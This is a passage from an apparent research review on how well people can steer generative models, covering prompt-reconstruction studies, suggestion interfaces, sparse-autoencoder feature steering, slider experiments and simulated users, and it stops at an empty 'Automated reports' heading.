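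Vafa and colleagues tested the effect of limiting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to one, two or three seeds. With one seed, the user's images started from the same noise as the goal. Users got closer to their goals when the model had fewer seeds, but the restricted model was worse at approximating 50 images from other generators. At the extreme, a model that returned the same picture for every prompt would have no steerability gap. The same concern arose with the handwritten digits, where a model with fewer possible outputs could be easier to search.

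Letting users choose the seed made no significant difference. The average DreamSim score was 0.674 with a choice and 0.672 without. Users did not know the goal image's seed and had almost no chance of finding it among more than four billion.

### Rewriting headlines

The same design works for text. Vafa and colleagues had five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrite news headlines in a particular style and tone. They then showed 62 people an original headline and its rewrite, and gave them five attempts to get the same model to produce that rewrite. To stop people from dictating the answer, they banned any word that appeared in the rewrite but not in the original.

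Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results. They judged the last headline closer to the goal than the first 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure ranged from 40% for GPT-4o to 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with 118 goals split among five models, that spread could easily be due to chance.

One participant tried to turn a headline about James Gandolfini's son into the title of a mock-academic study. The participant first asked for something like a sceptical scientific article and got fairly close, but then kept adding instructions about artistry, a parent-child relationship and simpler words until the last headline no longer sounded academic.

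The word ban, which doesn't apply to image prompts, probably explains some of the failures. A person who knows which word the model should use has to avoid it, so the task tests their skill at paraphrasing as much as it tests the model.

### Suggesting images instead of asking for words

Vafa and colleagues also tried replacing most of the writing with choices. The user writes one prompt and gets an image. In each of four further rounds, the program shows two variations, and the user picks one or keeps the current image. The program makes a variation by mixing the image's starting noise, *z*, with new random noise, *e*:

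*z*′ = [(1 − *s*)*z* + *se*] / √(*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

The number *s* sets the size of the change, and the denominator keeps the overall strength of the noise constant. At *s* = 0.1, the mixture is almost identical to the old noise. At *s* = 0.5, the old noise and the fresh random noise contribute equally. At *s* = 1, none of the old noise remains, so the result is another random image for the same prompt.

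The simpler version uses random variations. The other uses reinforcement learning to choose *s* for each round from ten levels between 0.1 and 1. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher reward. Bentley (2025), in *The Steerability of Generative Models*, calls this version Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering. Training on real people would have been expensive, so the program trained for 60,000 sessions with a simulated user. The simulated user started from a prompt that a person had written and always picked the image with the highest DreamSim similarity to the goal. The reward was the increase in similarity to the goal from the first image to the last.

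This method learns how large the changes should be in each round, but the direction of every change is random. Unlike preferential Bayesian optimisation, it does not build up an estimate of what the individual user wants.

In 2025, 500 people tested the three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Some goal images came from PixelProse captions, and others were geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words. The table gives the average gain in DreamSim similarity to the goal from the first image to the last, with standard errors in brackets, and how often the last image was closer to the goal than the first.

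| Method | Gain, PixelProse | Last image closer | Gain, tiles | Last image closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | 0.025 (0.010) | 55% | 0.029 (0.015) | 56% |
| Random suggestions | 0.040 (0.007) | 62% | 0.053 (0.005) | 67% |
| Suggestions with learned step sizes | 0.053 (0.008) | 74% | 0.072 (0.007) | 71% |

The learned suggestions gave more than twice the gain of prompts on both kinds of goal. Random suggestions gave 1.6 and 1.8 times the gain of prompts, so learning was needed to reach a twofold improvement. However, the difference between learned and random suggestions on PixelProse is only a little larger than its standard error, so the evidence that learning helps is much stronger on the tiles. The program was also trained on DreamSim, the measure later used to evaluate it.

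The rules of the comparison favoured suggestions over prompts. The score compared each user's first image with their last. Users choosing among suggestions could keep the current image if they disliked both variations, so a bad round didn't lower their score, but users who wrote a worse prompt on the fifth attempt were stuck with the result. People choosing among suggestions also saw nine images, compared with five for those writing prompts. Luck alone would therefore produce a gain for suggestions but not for prompts. Letting prompt writers see two images per attempt and keep their favourite would make the comparison fairer.

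The advantage may also depend on the model. In the main study, written prompts produced an average gain of 0.056 on the eight newer models, and users did about as well as people using learned suggestions on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two experiments had different participants and goals, but prompts may work better on models that follow them more closely.

### Assistants that ask questions

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, kept the prompt but trained a language model to ask the user about missing details before writing the final description. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs and removed up to 15 details from each. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the questions, and the reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the model's final version.

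When allowed one question for each missing detail, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% before training. When it could not ask questions, it recovered about 14%, much the same as the untrained version, so training had improved its questions and not its guesses. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, users matched photographs better with the trained assistant, while answering fewer questions and spending less time.

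The participants saw only one generated image per photograph, at the end of the session. They could not revise their descriptions after seeing it, so the study did not test whether they learned how the image model behaves. The targets were also photographs rather than images generated by the model.

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that asks users questions they can answer by choosing pictures. Someone who asks for a hiking app icon might choose between images of a mountain, a boot and a backpack. The program picks each question to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. In a study with 128 people, participants rated the results as 19.8% closer to their intentions than those from ordinary prompting. But they worked from their own ideas, without a target image. Some discovered preferences they had not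 been able to put into words, so their goals may have moved towards the images.

Users of current models do not always need to describe a picture in words. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, for example, refers to reference images as well as prompts. In a reconstruction study with such a model, participants could upload the target image unless the rules forbade it.

### What prompts can show about a model's insides

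A prompt-based test needs no access to the model's code or weights, so researchers can use it on closed commercial products and on models with very different designs. *GenCtrl* (2026) also treats a generative model as an opaque system, and it estimates, with probabilistic guarantees, which outputs are reachable and how far a user can control them.

The drawback of this generality is that the results provide little information about how the model represents anything. Suppose someone added a text box to the two rectangle models from the introduction, with a program that translates words into slider settings. For "8 wide and 2 high", the program would set model A's sliders to 8 and 2, and model B's to 5 and 3. Users would get the right rectangle from both and find them equally easy to steer, even though model B's latent space is entangled.

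A failure is just as hard to trace, because the user may have described the target badly, the model may have learned a different meaning for a word, or the seed may have produced the wrong layout. The test also does not show whether a single internal direction controls the property the user failed to reproduce.

*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* compares two ways to produce a concept in an image: prompting the model and directly changing its internal activity. The training data was deliberately flawed, with some concepts rare, some missing from the captions, and some always appearing together. As the data got worse, prompts quickly became less effective, but researchers could often still produce a concept reliably by changing the model's internal activity. A few training examples were enough to make a concept reachable this way. Where researchers intervened mattered a great deal,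 and some concepts were reachable only at certain stages of the model's processing.

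## Steering with thousands of sparse features

Changing a model's internal activity directly requires knowing which part to change. The activity consists of unlabelled numbers, and one number may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents the activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person would recognise, such as red fabric, and can serve as a control.

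### From activity to features and back

A diffusion transformer, a common type of image generator, divides the picture into a grid of patches. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every patch. SANA-Sprint, a fast generator of this type, uses a 32 by 32 grid with 1,152 numbers per patch.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic equations for encoding and decoding:

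*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *x* is the activity, *z* lists how active each feature is, and *x̂* is the rebuilt activity. *E*, *D*, *a* and *b* are numbers that the SAE learns. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature stays off unless its pattern is present. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their activity. Training minimises

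‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ*z*ᵢ

The training loss for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Unlike the autoencoders in the slider studies, an SAE usually has a code much longer than its input. For SANA-Sprint, one set of SAEs turned 1,152 numbers into 18,432 features, and one version allowed at most 64 to be active in any patch.

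Suppose the activity has only two numbers. The direction for "fabric" is (1, 0), and the direction for "red" is (0.6, 0.8). A patch of grey dress might have the activity (5, 0), which is 5 units of fabric. Adding 2 units of red gives (6.2, 1.6), and the later layers then process the patch as if it had contained red fabric. Unlike principal components, these directions are not at right angles, and they can't all be when there are more features than numbers.

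### Finding one control among 18,432

Dang and colleagues advised showing the public three to five sliders, and SliderSpace found 64 directions per subject. Nobody can try 18,432 features by hand, so the first problem is finding the right one. A person or a language model could label them all, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, built a search tool that needs no labels. It works like this:

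1. The generator makes 10,000 images. For each feature, the program finds the 64 images that activate it most and cuts out the most active patch with a little of its surroundings.
2. SigLIP 2, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared space, turns each cut-out into a list of numbers called an embedding. The program averages the 64 embeddings, giving more weight to the stronger activations.
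3. The user types a description, such as "red dress". SigLIP 2 embeds the text, and the program picks the feature whose average is closest to it.
4. Another model outlines the dress in the original image.
5. The generator makes the image again from the same prompt and noise, while the program adds the feature's direction to every patch inside the outline.

The user can look at the cut-outs to check whether the feature really has to do with red things.

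Because "red dress" names an object as well as a colour, step 3 can pick a feature that responds to dresses of every colour. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress". For example, if embeddings had just two numbers, one for dresses and one for redness, "red dress" might be at (0.8, 0.6) and "dress" at (1, 0). A feature for dresses in general, at (1, 0), would match "red dress" better than a feature for red things, at (0, 1), scoring 0.8 against 0.6. After the subtraction, the query would be (−0.2, 0.6), and the feature for red things would match better, scoring 0.6 against −0.2.

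For step 5, the change to each patch's activity *h* is

*h*′ = *h* + *MρRu*

*M* is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, *u* is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and *R* is the typical length of the activity at that layer. The user controls the strength, *ρ*. If *R* is 10, a strength of 0.2 adds 2 units of the feature, as in the grey dress example.

Increasing the strength does not always help. In the "red dress" example, doubling it from 0.15 to 0.30 did not make the dress match the description any better, but nearly doubled the change in the rest of the picture. The outline limits where the program adds the direction, but later layers exchange information between patches, so the effects can spread. A user who watched only the dress could keep raising the strength without noticing the changes elsewhere.

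### Testing the search on 1,000 cases

Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs, covering two generators, five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the data. An SAE could rebuild the activity almost perfectly and still provide few controls, as with one that captured 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its features in use. A feature that rarely activates has no set of cut-outs, so the search cannot find it.

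The steering test used the 30 SAEs from the middle layer. It paired each of 100 requested changes, such as a metal chair or curly hair, with ten starting prompts, for 1,000 cases in total. Half the prompts left the property unspecified, and the other half contradicted the requested change, for example by asking for a green dress when the goal was a red one. SigLIP 2 measured how much closer the edited region came to the description.

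The main reference method used information unavailable to the search. It generated a second image from a prompt that included the change, subtracted the original activity from the new activity in the outlined region, and used the difference as its direction. The table compares this method with the best single feature and with generating an image from the new prompt. Gains and changes outside the region are in thousandths, and smaller outside changes are better.

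| Generator | New prompt: gain | Outside change | Paired activity: gain | Outside change | Best single feature: gain | Outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 37.9 | 393 | 38.8 | 147 | 33.4 | 166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 36.4 | 290 | 29.0 | 60 | 22.6 | 54 |
| SANA (slower version) | 39.3 | 421 | 34.8 | 219 | 30.0 | 242 |

A single feature achieved up to 86% of the paired method's gain with the best of 15 SAEs, and the averages for the three generators were 79%, 69% and 82%. The best features achieved a smaller gain than the new prompt but changed the rest of the picture much less. Colours and textures were fairly easy to change, while changes of state or shape, such as opening an umbrella, were harder.

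The program tried ten strengths for each case and kept the one with the highest gain. A careful user would also try several strengths. But the best of ten scores can look like an improvement by luck alone, as can the best of several prompts. Steering with randomly chosen features would have shown how much of the gain came from this selection, but the test did not include them.

There is better evidence that the choice of feature matters. Subtracting the object from the query gave a higher average gain in all 45 comparisons, and both kinds of search had the same ten strengths to choose from. In a separate experiment on removing art styles from SANA-Sprint's images, Xu and colleagues did use mismatched features as a control. The matching feature removed the style in 53.8% of cases, compared with 3.5% for the mismatched one.

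The steering test also used SigLIP 2 to help choose the feature, set its strength and score the result. If SigLIP 2 misclassifies some odd texture as wood, the search may select a feature for that texture, and the edit will still score well. No people judged these edits or tried to make them, so the 86% doesn't measure how well a user would do with the tool.

### Responding to a concept and producing it

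The search in *D-Scope* selects features by what activates them, which may not be a good guide to what they do when a user turns them up. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) showed this problem in language models.

One feature in an early layer of Google's Gemma 2 model responded strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up moderately did not bring the word into the text. Turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to have recorded that the model had just read "primary", which later layers used to predict the next word. By contrast, a feature in a later layer did not respond especially to "hair", but turning it up to a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

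The encoder determines when a feature is active, but the effect of adding the feature depends on its decoder direction and the model's later layers. Training links the encoder and decoder only by requiring the SAE to reconstruct existing activations, so it doesn't test what the model does when a feature is added where it normally wouldn't be active.

Arad and colleagues measured both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. They first listed the 20 words most closely associated with each feature's direction. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those words. For the output score, they turned the feature up after the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the listed words became. Features in the first half of the model's layers tended to have high input scores, features in the last third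 had high output scores, and few features had both.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, found that simple methods outperformed SAEs. Arad and colleagues removed features with low output scores and reported scores two to three times as high as the benchmark's SAE results. Filtering explains only part of that improvement, because their unfiltered SAEs already scored higher than the benchmark's. Filtering raised their own SAEs' score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Ordinary prompting scored about 1.07. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features were removed, and a user who wanted one of those concepts would still have no good control.

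Even when a feature scores low, similar features may be useful for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing only the features most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer a language model. SAEs sometimes split one concept among several similar features, so adding these to the selection may help.

Image models may not divide the work between layers in the same way, but a program should probably still test each feature before offering it as a control, by turning it up on a few neutral pictures and checking what changes. The resulting pictures could also serve as previews, like the small faces on Dang and colleagues' filmstrip sliders.

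### Starting from the concept

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, tested the same features by using them to remove an object from some images and add it to others. The method uses SDXL-Turbo to generate 25 images of a named object, such as a frog, and a second model outlines the object in each image. The program then ranks the features by their share of the activity inside these outlines, compared with their share inside the outlines of other objects.

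The program uses a simple classifier to choose how many features to keep. The classifier separates patches of frog from patches of background, and the program keeps the smallest set of top-ranked features that gives 95% of the accuracy achieved with all of them. It uses another classifier to set how strongly to change those features. To remove a frog, it finds the weakest change that leaves no more than 5% of the frog patches classified as frog. To insert one, it finds the weakest change that gets at least 95% of another object's patches classified as frog. Neither step requires generating new images for each setting.

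The table gives the results for five of the 20 objects. The removal score is the average of the share of images that no longer show the object and the share of images of other objects that still show theirs after the change. A score of 0.5 usually means the change had little effect. The insertion score divides the change in an image classifier's score for the added object by the average change for the other 19, so a score of 1 means the added object's score changed by the same amount as that average. "Searched" strengths come from a slower method that generates images at several strengths and keeps the strength that works best for removal.

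| Object | Removal, automatic | Removal, searched | Insertion, automatic | Insertion, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Birds | 0.51 | 1.00 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Humans | 0.51 | 0.51 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Frogs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Jellyfish | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The frog features removed frogs perfectly but had no special effect when added to other pictures. The human features showed the opposite pattern. The bird features worked in both directions, but the automatic removal strength was far too weak. In all of these cases, a user who turned up a poor control would see a disappointing picture without knowing whether to change the feature or the strength.

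These results are rough because each object had only 19 insertion images and the insertion score measures the size of a change but not its direction. Making a picture look less like a frog would therefore also raise the score. Insertion is also the harder task in one respect, because the prompt still specifies the original object.

Baker's main claim is that ESSI needs much less computation than SAeUron, an earlier method that tests many combinations of features and strengths by generating images. Choosing the features took ESSI about 28 trillion calculations per object, roughly 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron. SAeUron was better at removal, averaging 0.85 against ESSI's 0.83 with automatic strengths and 0.96 against 0.91 with searched ones. ESSI's best results also depended on searching for strengths, which took another 31 quadrillion calculations. Including that search reduces ESSI's computational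 advantage from 9,000 times to about 8.

*D-Scope* lets a user search with any description and returns one feature, with pictures the user can inspect. *ESSI* needs new images and outlines for each concept, but it can combine several features when no single one is enough.

### A continuous control for one word

A prompt can ask for "a slight smile" or "a wide grin", but few wordings fall between them. *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman et al., 2025) made the strength of attributes like these continuous by applying an SAE to the text instead of the picture. Many image generators use a network called T5 to turn each piece of the prompt into a list of numbers, and *SAEdit* trained an SAE with 65,536 features on these lists.

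To make a control for laughing, the program compares prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing" and keeps the features that increase most from one to the other. It does this for 100 pairs of prompts and extracts the direction they have in common. The user then chooses a word in the prompt and a strength:

new word = decode(encode(word) + strength × direction)

Applying the change only to the word "woman" can make the woman laugh while the child beside her stays serious. The program applies the change gently in the early steps of noise removal, which set the layout, and more strongly later. Because the program leaves the generator unchanged, the same directions worked with both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

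Some properties remained entangled. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suspect that the SAE can't fully separate properties that the image model itself links. Adding or removing a few features by hand sometimes gave a cleaner edit than the automatic selection alone.

In a user study, participants saw the same edit at three strengths, made by *SAEdit* and by one of four other methods, and chose the set they preferred. They preferred *SAEdit* overall in 70% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the other method. One question asked which edits were clearer and more gradual, so the 390 responses provide some evidence that the strength control behaves smoothly. But participants compared finished pictures and never moved the control themselves.

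### Public tools, but no matching study

People can already try sparse features themselves. The demo for *One-Step is Enough* shows which features are active in an image from Stable Diffusion XL and which pictures activate each one most, and lets users paint a feature onto part of the image. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduced a similar painting tool called Paint With Ember. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* offers a searchable library of more than 50,000 features, previews of what each one does, and a playground for changing them. *D-Scope* also has an online demo.

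*A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* lists painting directly on a diffusion model's internal feature maps as an opportunity for new interfaces. Existing demos come close to this, but no published study seems to have had people steer sparse features towards a given target. We therefore don't know how quickly users find the right feature, how often they overshoot, or whether they learn anything about the model.

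Such a study would be easy to set up. The experimenter could pick a feature and a strength, generate the target, and give the user the same prompt, noise and outline, so that the user could reproduce the target exactly. Even if users could change only one feature, choosing from ten strengths, there would be 184,320 possible settings. Trying them all at five seconds each would take 256 hours, so users would need a search tool, and their scores would depend heavily on its quality. Giving half the users the correct feature at the start would show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the control and how much in setting it. The study would also have to score the final picture rather than the choice of feature, because several features may make almost the same change.

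## Why manual probing is hard to make systematic

Researchers have asked people to match targets using sliders, maps, suggestions and prompts, but the studies also differ in many other ways. The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Control | Target | Reachable? | Feedback during the task | Measure of success | Separate test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, shapes and curves | Five sliders | Output from a random code | Yes | Running percentage | 90% agreement | Three students thinking aloud |
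| Ross and colleagues, digits | Five or ten dimensions, some with digit buttons | Output from a random code | Yes | Running percentage | 75% overlap | Ten students' labels and comments |
| Dang and colleagues, faces | One to ten sliders | Face shifted along the same sliders | Yes | Picture, with or without previews | User presses "done"; distance from target | Ratings only |
| Evirgen and Chen, GANzilla | Groups of random directions | One edit applied to several faces | Yes | Edited faces | Rank among 1,000 random edits | None |
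| Li and colleagues, animals | Map or eight sliders | Random animal | Almost certainly not | Picture | Distance from target | Comments only |
| Owaki and colleagues, wheels | Choice among four wheels | Usable wheel | With nine parameters, yes; with five dimensions, roughly | Four new wheels | Overlap after 20 choices | None |
| Strohm and colleagues, faces | Rankings of six faces | Photograph held in memory | Unknown | None until the end | Ratings and a line-up | None |
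| Harrison and colleagues, words | One slider per person | A word | No single right answer | Picture or sound | Other people's ratings | None |
| Vafa and colleagues, prompts | Five prompts | Image from the same model | Only with the right seed | Image after each prompt | Ratings and automatic similarity | None |
| Xu and colleagues, sparse features | One feature at ten strengths | A description | Unknown | Automatic score | Gain in that score | No people took part |

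Success means something different in almost every row of the table. Participants in the digit study succeeded when they reached 75% overlap with the target, while those in the face study decided when they had finished. In the wheel study, every search ended after 20 choices, so nobody could fail. Only Ross and colleagues had people describe what individual controls did, and just 13 people took part in those sessions.

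### Ten sliders and almost ten million pictures

Ten sliders with five settings each allow 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Someone who tries every setting of each slider while keeping the others fixed sees about 50 of them, or one in 195,000. At five seconds per picture, those 50 take about four minutes, while all the combinations would take more than 18 months without a break. The filmstrip panel that Dang and colleagues built shows the same small sample at once, as ten rows of five previews.

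The 50 pictures don't show how the sliders combine. Ten sliders form 45 pairs with 25 combinations of settings each, so checking every pair takes up to 1,125 pictures, or about an hour and a half. Checking every group of three takes up to 15,000 pictures, or about 21 hours. The results apply only to one starting image.

Random targets give a fair estimate of how well people do on average, but they are a poor way to find rare problems. Suppose a slider misbehaves in 1% of the latent space. Each participant in the wheel study had ten random targets per condition, which gives only a 10% chance of including one from that region. A 95% chance would take about 300 targets.

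Designers can make full coverage possible by offering fewer controls. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, the Identikit Game, in which players turn a starting image into a target by adjusting latent dimensions. The game picks the two most relevant dimensions and lays out their outputs on a grid. Players can inspect the whole grid, but it doesn't show what the other dimensions do.

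### Blind search in one pass or 165

A user who ignores what the sliders mean can still move each one to wherever the score is best, go on to the next, and repeat. How well this works depends on how the sliders' effects overlap. In model B from the introduction, the width is *z*₁ + *z*₂ and the height is *z*₁ − *z*₂. In a new model C, both sliders again affect both properties:

width = *z*₁ + 0.9*z*₂

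height = 0.9*z*₁ + *z*₂

The user starts from a 4 by 4 square and has to make an 8 by 2 rectangle. The score is the squared error in width plus the squared error in height, so it starts at 16 + 4 = 20, and lower is better.

In model B, the best the user can do with slider 1 is a 5 by 5 square, which lowers the score to 18. Moving slider 2 then produces the 8 by 2 rectangle exactly. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the sliders' distances from their correct settings, the score is

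(*e*₁ + *e*₂)² + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)² = 2*e*₁² + 2*e*₂²

The two sliders appear in separate terms, so the best position for one does not depend on the other, and one pass is enough.

In model C, the score is (*e*₁ + 0.9*e*₂)² + (0.9*e*₁ + *e*₂)². For a given *e*₂, the score is lowest at *e*₁ = −(1.8/1.81)*e*₂, or about −0.994*e*₂. Slider 1 therefore ends up almost as far from its correct setting as slider 2 is, in the opposite direction. The same happens when the user moves slider 2, so a full pass reduces the slider error by only about 1.1%.

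| Full passes | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 by 4 | 4 by 4 |
| 1 | 8 by 2 | 4.9 by 4.8 |
| 10 | – | 5.2 by 4.5 |
| 50 | – | 6.2 by 3.6 |
| 100 | – | 7.0 by 2.9 |
| 165 | – | 7.5 by 2.4 |

Blind search is slow on model C because its two sliders do nearly the same thing. Mixing width and height does not by itself make search slow, since models B and C both mix them in both sliders. The disentanglement score DCI would be zero for model B and almost zero for model C.

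A user can therefore complete a target without understanding the sliders, because blind search solves model B in one pass. Users can also fail when the sliders are meaningful. Model C's sliders can be sensibly described as "larger, and slightly wider" and "larger, and slightly taller". A user who works this out can reach the target by raising slider 1 by about 30.5 and lowering slider 2 by about 29.5. But the first move produces a rectangle about 34 by 31, which scores so much worse than the starting square that nobody following the score would make it.

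### Design choices that change the score

Blind search can succeed or fail depending on the distance measure. In model B, it goes directly to the target with squared error but gets stuck at 75% with the overlap score from the digit study.

A measure can also suit one model better than another. Ross and colleagues first scored the digits with the measure they had used for shapes, which compares shades of grey. Pilot users found it confusing with models such as the β-TCVAE, whose digits often fade from white to black, so the researchers made every pixel black or white before comparing the images. For sparse features, Xu and colleagues found that subtracting the object's name from the search led to larger changes in the intended region but did not consistently keep the rest of the picture unchanged, so the better search method depends on which of these two results a study scores.

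The choice of starting output and target matters too. If the target in model C is an 8 by 8 square instead of an 8 by 2 rectangle, a single blind move from the 4 by 4 square gives 8.2 by 7.8. Model C would look easy in a study where the targets differ from the starting outputs mainly in size, and nearly impossible in one where they differ in shape.

Stopping rules affect both the completion rate and which attempts the researchers analyse. Ross and colleagues let participants skip a task after roughly twice the median time from small pilot studies, so the completion rate also depended on how long participants were willing to continue. Dang and colleagues set no time limit, and each added slider cut by about 30% the odds that a participant would mark a task as done. Their counts of slider moves leave out skipped tasks, so the counts for ten sliders come from a more selective set of attempts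 than the counts for one.

Different interfaces can help with different questions. Vanbrabant and colleagues had 16 computer scientists examine an image classifier using two kinds of map. One was a fixed plot of existing images, and the other let users select points between the images and see what a VAE generated there. The interactive map made it much easier to work out what would have to change in an image for it to be classified differently. The fixed plot sometimes showed the boundaries between classes more clearly. The two maps also arranged the images by different methods, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the generated images.

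Exclusion rules can affect comparisons between tasks as well as between models. In the guessing task on shapes and curves, Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who got the practice questions wrong, which left 71% of those who saw latent traversals and 91% of those who saw grouped examples. For interactive reconstruction on the same data, they kept everyone who finished, but participants had to solve the practice questions before they could continue, so the two tasks selected participants differently.

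### Different training runs, different dimensions

Even a perfect procedure measures only the particular model that people used. Training the same kind of model again may produce different latent dimensions, and the theorem that Locatello and colleagues proved explains why training without labels can't rule this out. It concerns codes whose dimensions are independent:

*p*(*z*) = ∏ᵢ *p*(*z*ᵢ)

If there are at least two dimensions, there are infinitely many reversible functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z* and

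∂*f*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every *i* and *j*

The second condition means that a change in any one of the old dimensions changes all the new ones.

Suppose a training method finds the meaningful dimensions *z* perfectly. It would find the same dimensions for a second generator that uses the mixed code *f*(*z*), because both generators produce the same pictures equally often. The method must therefore be wrong about at least one of the generators.

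Real methods and data may still favour the meaningful dimensions, but Locatello and colleagues argue that researchers should state which assumptions they rely on.

In one experiment, researchers trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set the starting point for training. The penalty strength and seed seemed to matter more than the method. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that different scores sometimes differ on which models are disentangled.

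A VAE's encoder gives each image a range of possible codes, and researchers usually use the middle of that range as the image's code. As Locatello and colleagues strengthened the penalties, codes drawn at random from these ranges generally became less correlated across dimensions, but the middle values generally became more correlated. Sliders that take their starting positions from the middle values could therefore be more closely linked, even though the training was meant to make the dimensions independent.

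For interactive reconstruction, comparing two trained models therefore gives weak evidence about the methods that produced them. In the digit study, everyone assigned to the β-TCVAE used the same trained model. Adding participants would measure that model more precisely but would not show whether another β-TCVAE would do as well. Testing ten training runs in each of the study's seven conditions, with 15 people per run, would take 1,050 participants. Retraining can also make users' knowledge out of date, because slider 3 may do something quite different in the new model.

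Some researchers train several models and report the best. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trains every model with ten seeds and reports, for each family of models, the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. This was seed 1 for ordinary VAEs and seed 10 for β-VAEs, so the paper presents the families separately and warns that they are not directly comparable. It also acknowledges that its results show the best case, not a typical run. Low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee meaningful dimensions. Models A and B draw exactly the same rectangles, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them.

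*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) discusses ways around the problem, including training with limited or weak supervision and choosing models by how stable their results are. A few labels can rule out many of the entangled solutions. Stability is less conclusive, because a method could learn the same entangled dimensions every time.

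### Fixed procedures

Shared targets, distance measures, time limits and exclusion rules would make studies easier to compare. Owaki and colleagues controlled several of these in their wheel study. They also arranged the ten targets in a Williams design, in which each target directly follows every other target equally often.

One set of rules may not suit every kind of output. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing the distance measure and thresholds separately for each application, since a threshold that works for curves may be wrong for handwriting. A compromise is to save every attempt in full, as they did, so that others can rescore the attempts with a different measure or threshold. Rescoring would not remove every effect of the original rules, because participants who saw a running score may have used it to guide their adjustments.

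A program can also choose which slider the user moves at each step, as in Gibbs Sampling with People. This ensures that each slider gets equal attention, but users no longer choose what to move next, and in the digit study that choice was one of the clearest signs of understanding.

### Simulated users and AI agents

A simulated user can make many more attempts than a group of participants. In a study by Owaki and colleagues, the simulated user made 20,000 choices in each space, with ten repeats of 20 choices for each of 100 targets. The 40 human participants made 8,000 choices in each condition. Both the simulated user and the participants got better matches with the five latent dimensions than with the nine original parameters.

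This is good evidence from 2026 that a very simple simulated user can predict which of two search spaces will work better for people. But it is a single comparison of averages, so it does not show that the simulated user would have chosen the same wheels as a person. The simulated user also made its choices using the overlap measure that determined the final score, while people had to judge overlap by eye.

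In 2025 research on prompts, Vafa and colleagues trained their suggestion program on simulated users. The program then helped real people, although its advantage over random suggestions was clear only for tile patterns. The researchers also collected 18,550 human ratings of prompts and images. Repeating the analysis with two automatic similarity measures produced patterns consistent with those ratings, so automatic scoring could replace some human raters. People are still needed to write the prompts, although the study's blind rewriting test shows how a program can provide a baseline for how much improvement comes from luck.

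Choosing the closest picture is easy to simulate because it requires no knowledge of the dimensions. Using sliders is harder to simulate because the result depends on how quickly the simulated user learns and what it can remember. A very capable program could move slider 1 by one unit, note the change in width and height, do the same with slider 2, and solve two equations for the correct settings. It would solve rectangle models A, B and C equally fast, so its scores would not show that people would find A much easier.

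A deliberately simple program might be more informative. Ross and colleagues published their trained models, so someone could run the one-slider-at-a-time search on them and compare its completion rates with people's. If the search, like people, struggled with the autoencoder and succeeded with the ground-truth model, we could explain the human results without assuming that people understood the models. If it did equally well with both, the case for understanding would be much stronger.

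AI agents may be too weak or too strong to stand in for people, depending on the task. In August 2026, Cherep and colleagues reported that language models moved sliders so poorly that the researchers switched to two-way choices. However, *Expertise elevates AI usage* found that a GPT-based agent using prompts copied images about as well as people did. Even an agent that matches people's average score may be a poor substitute, because it may struggle with different targets. A better check would be to give people and the agent the same dozen models and compare which ones each found difficult.

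### Automated reports

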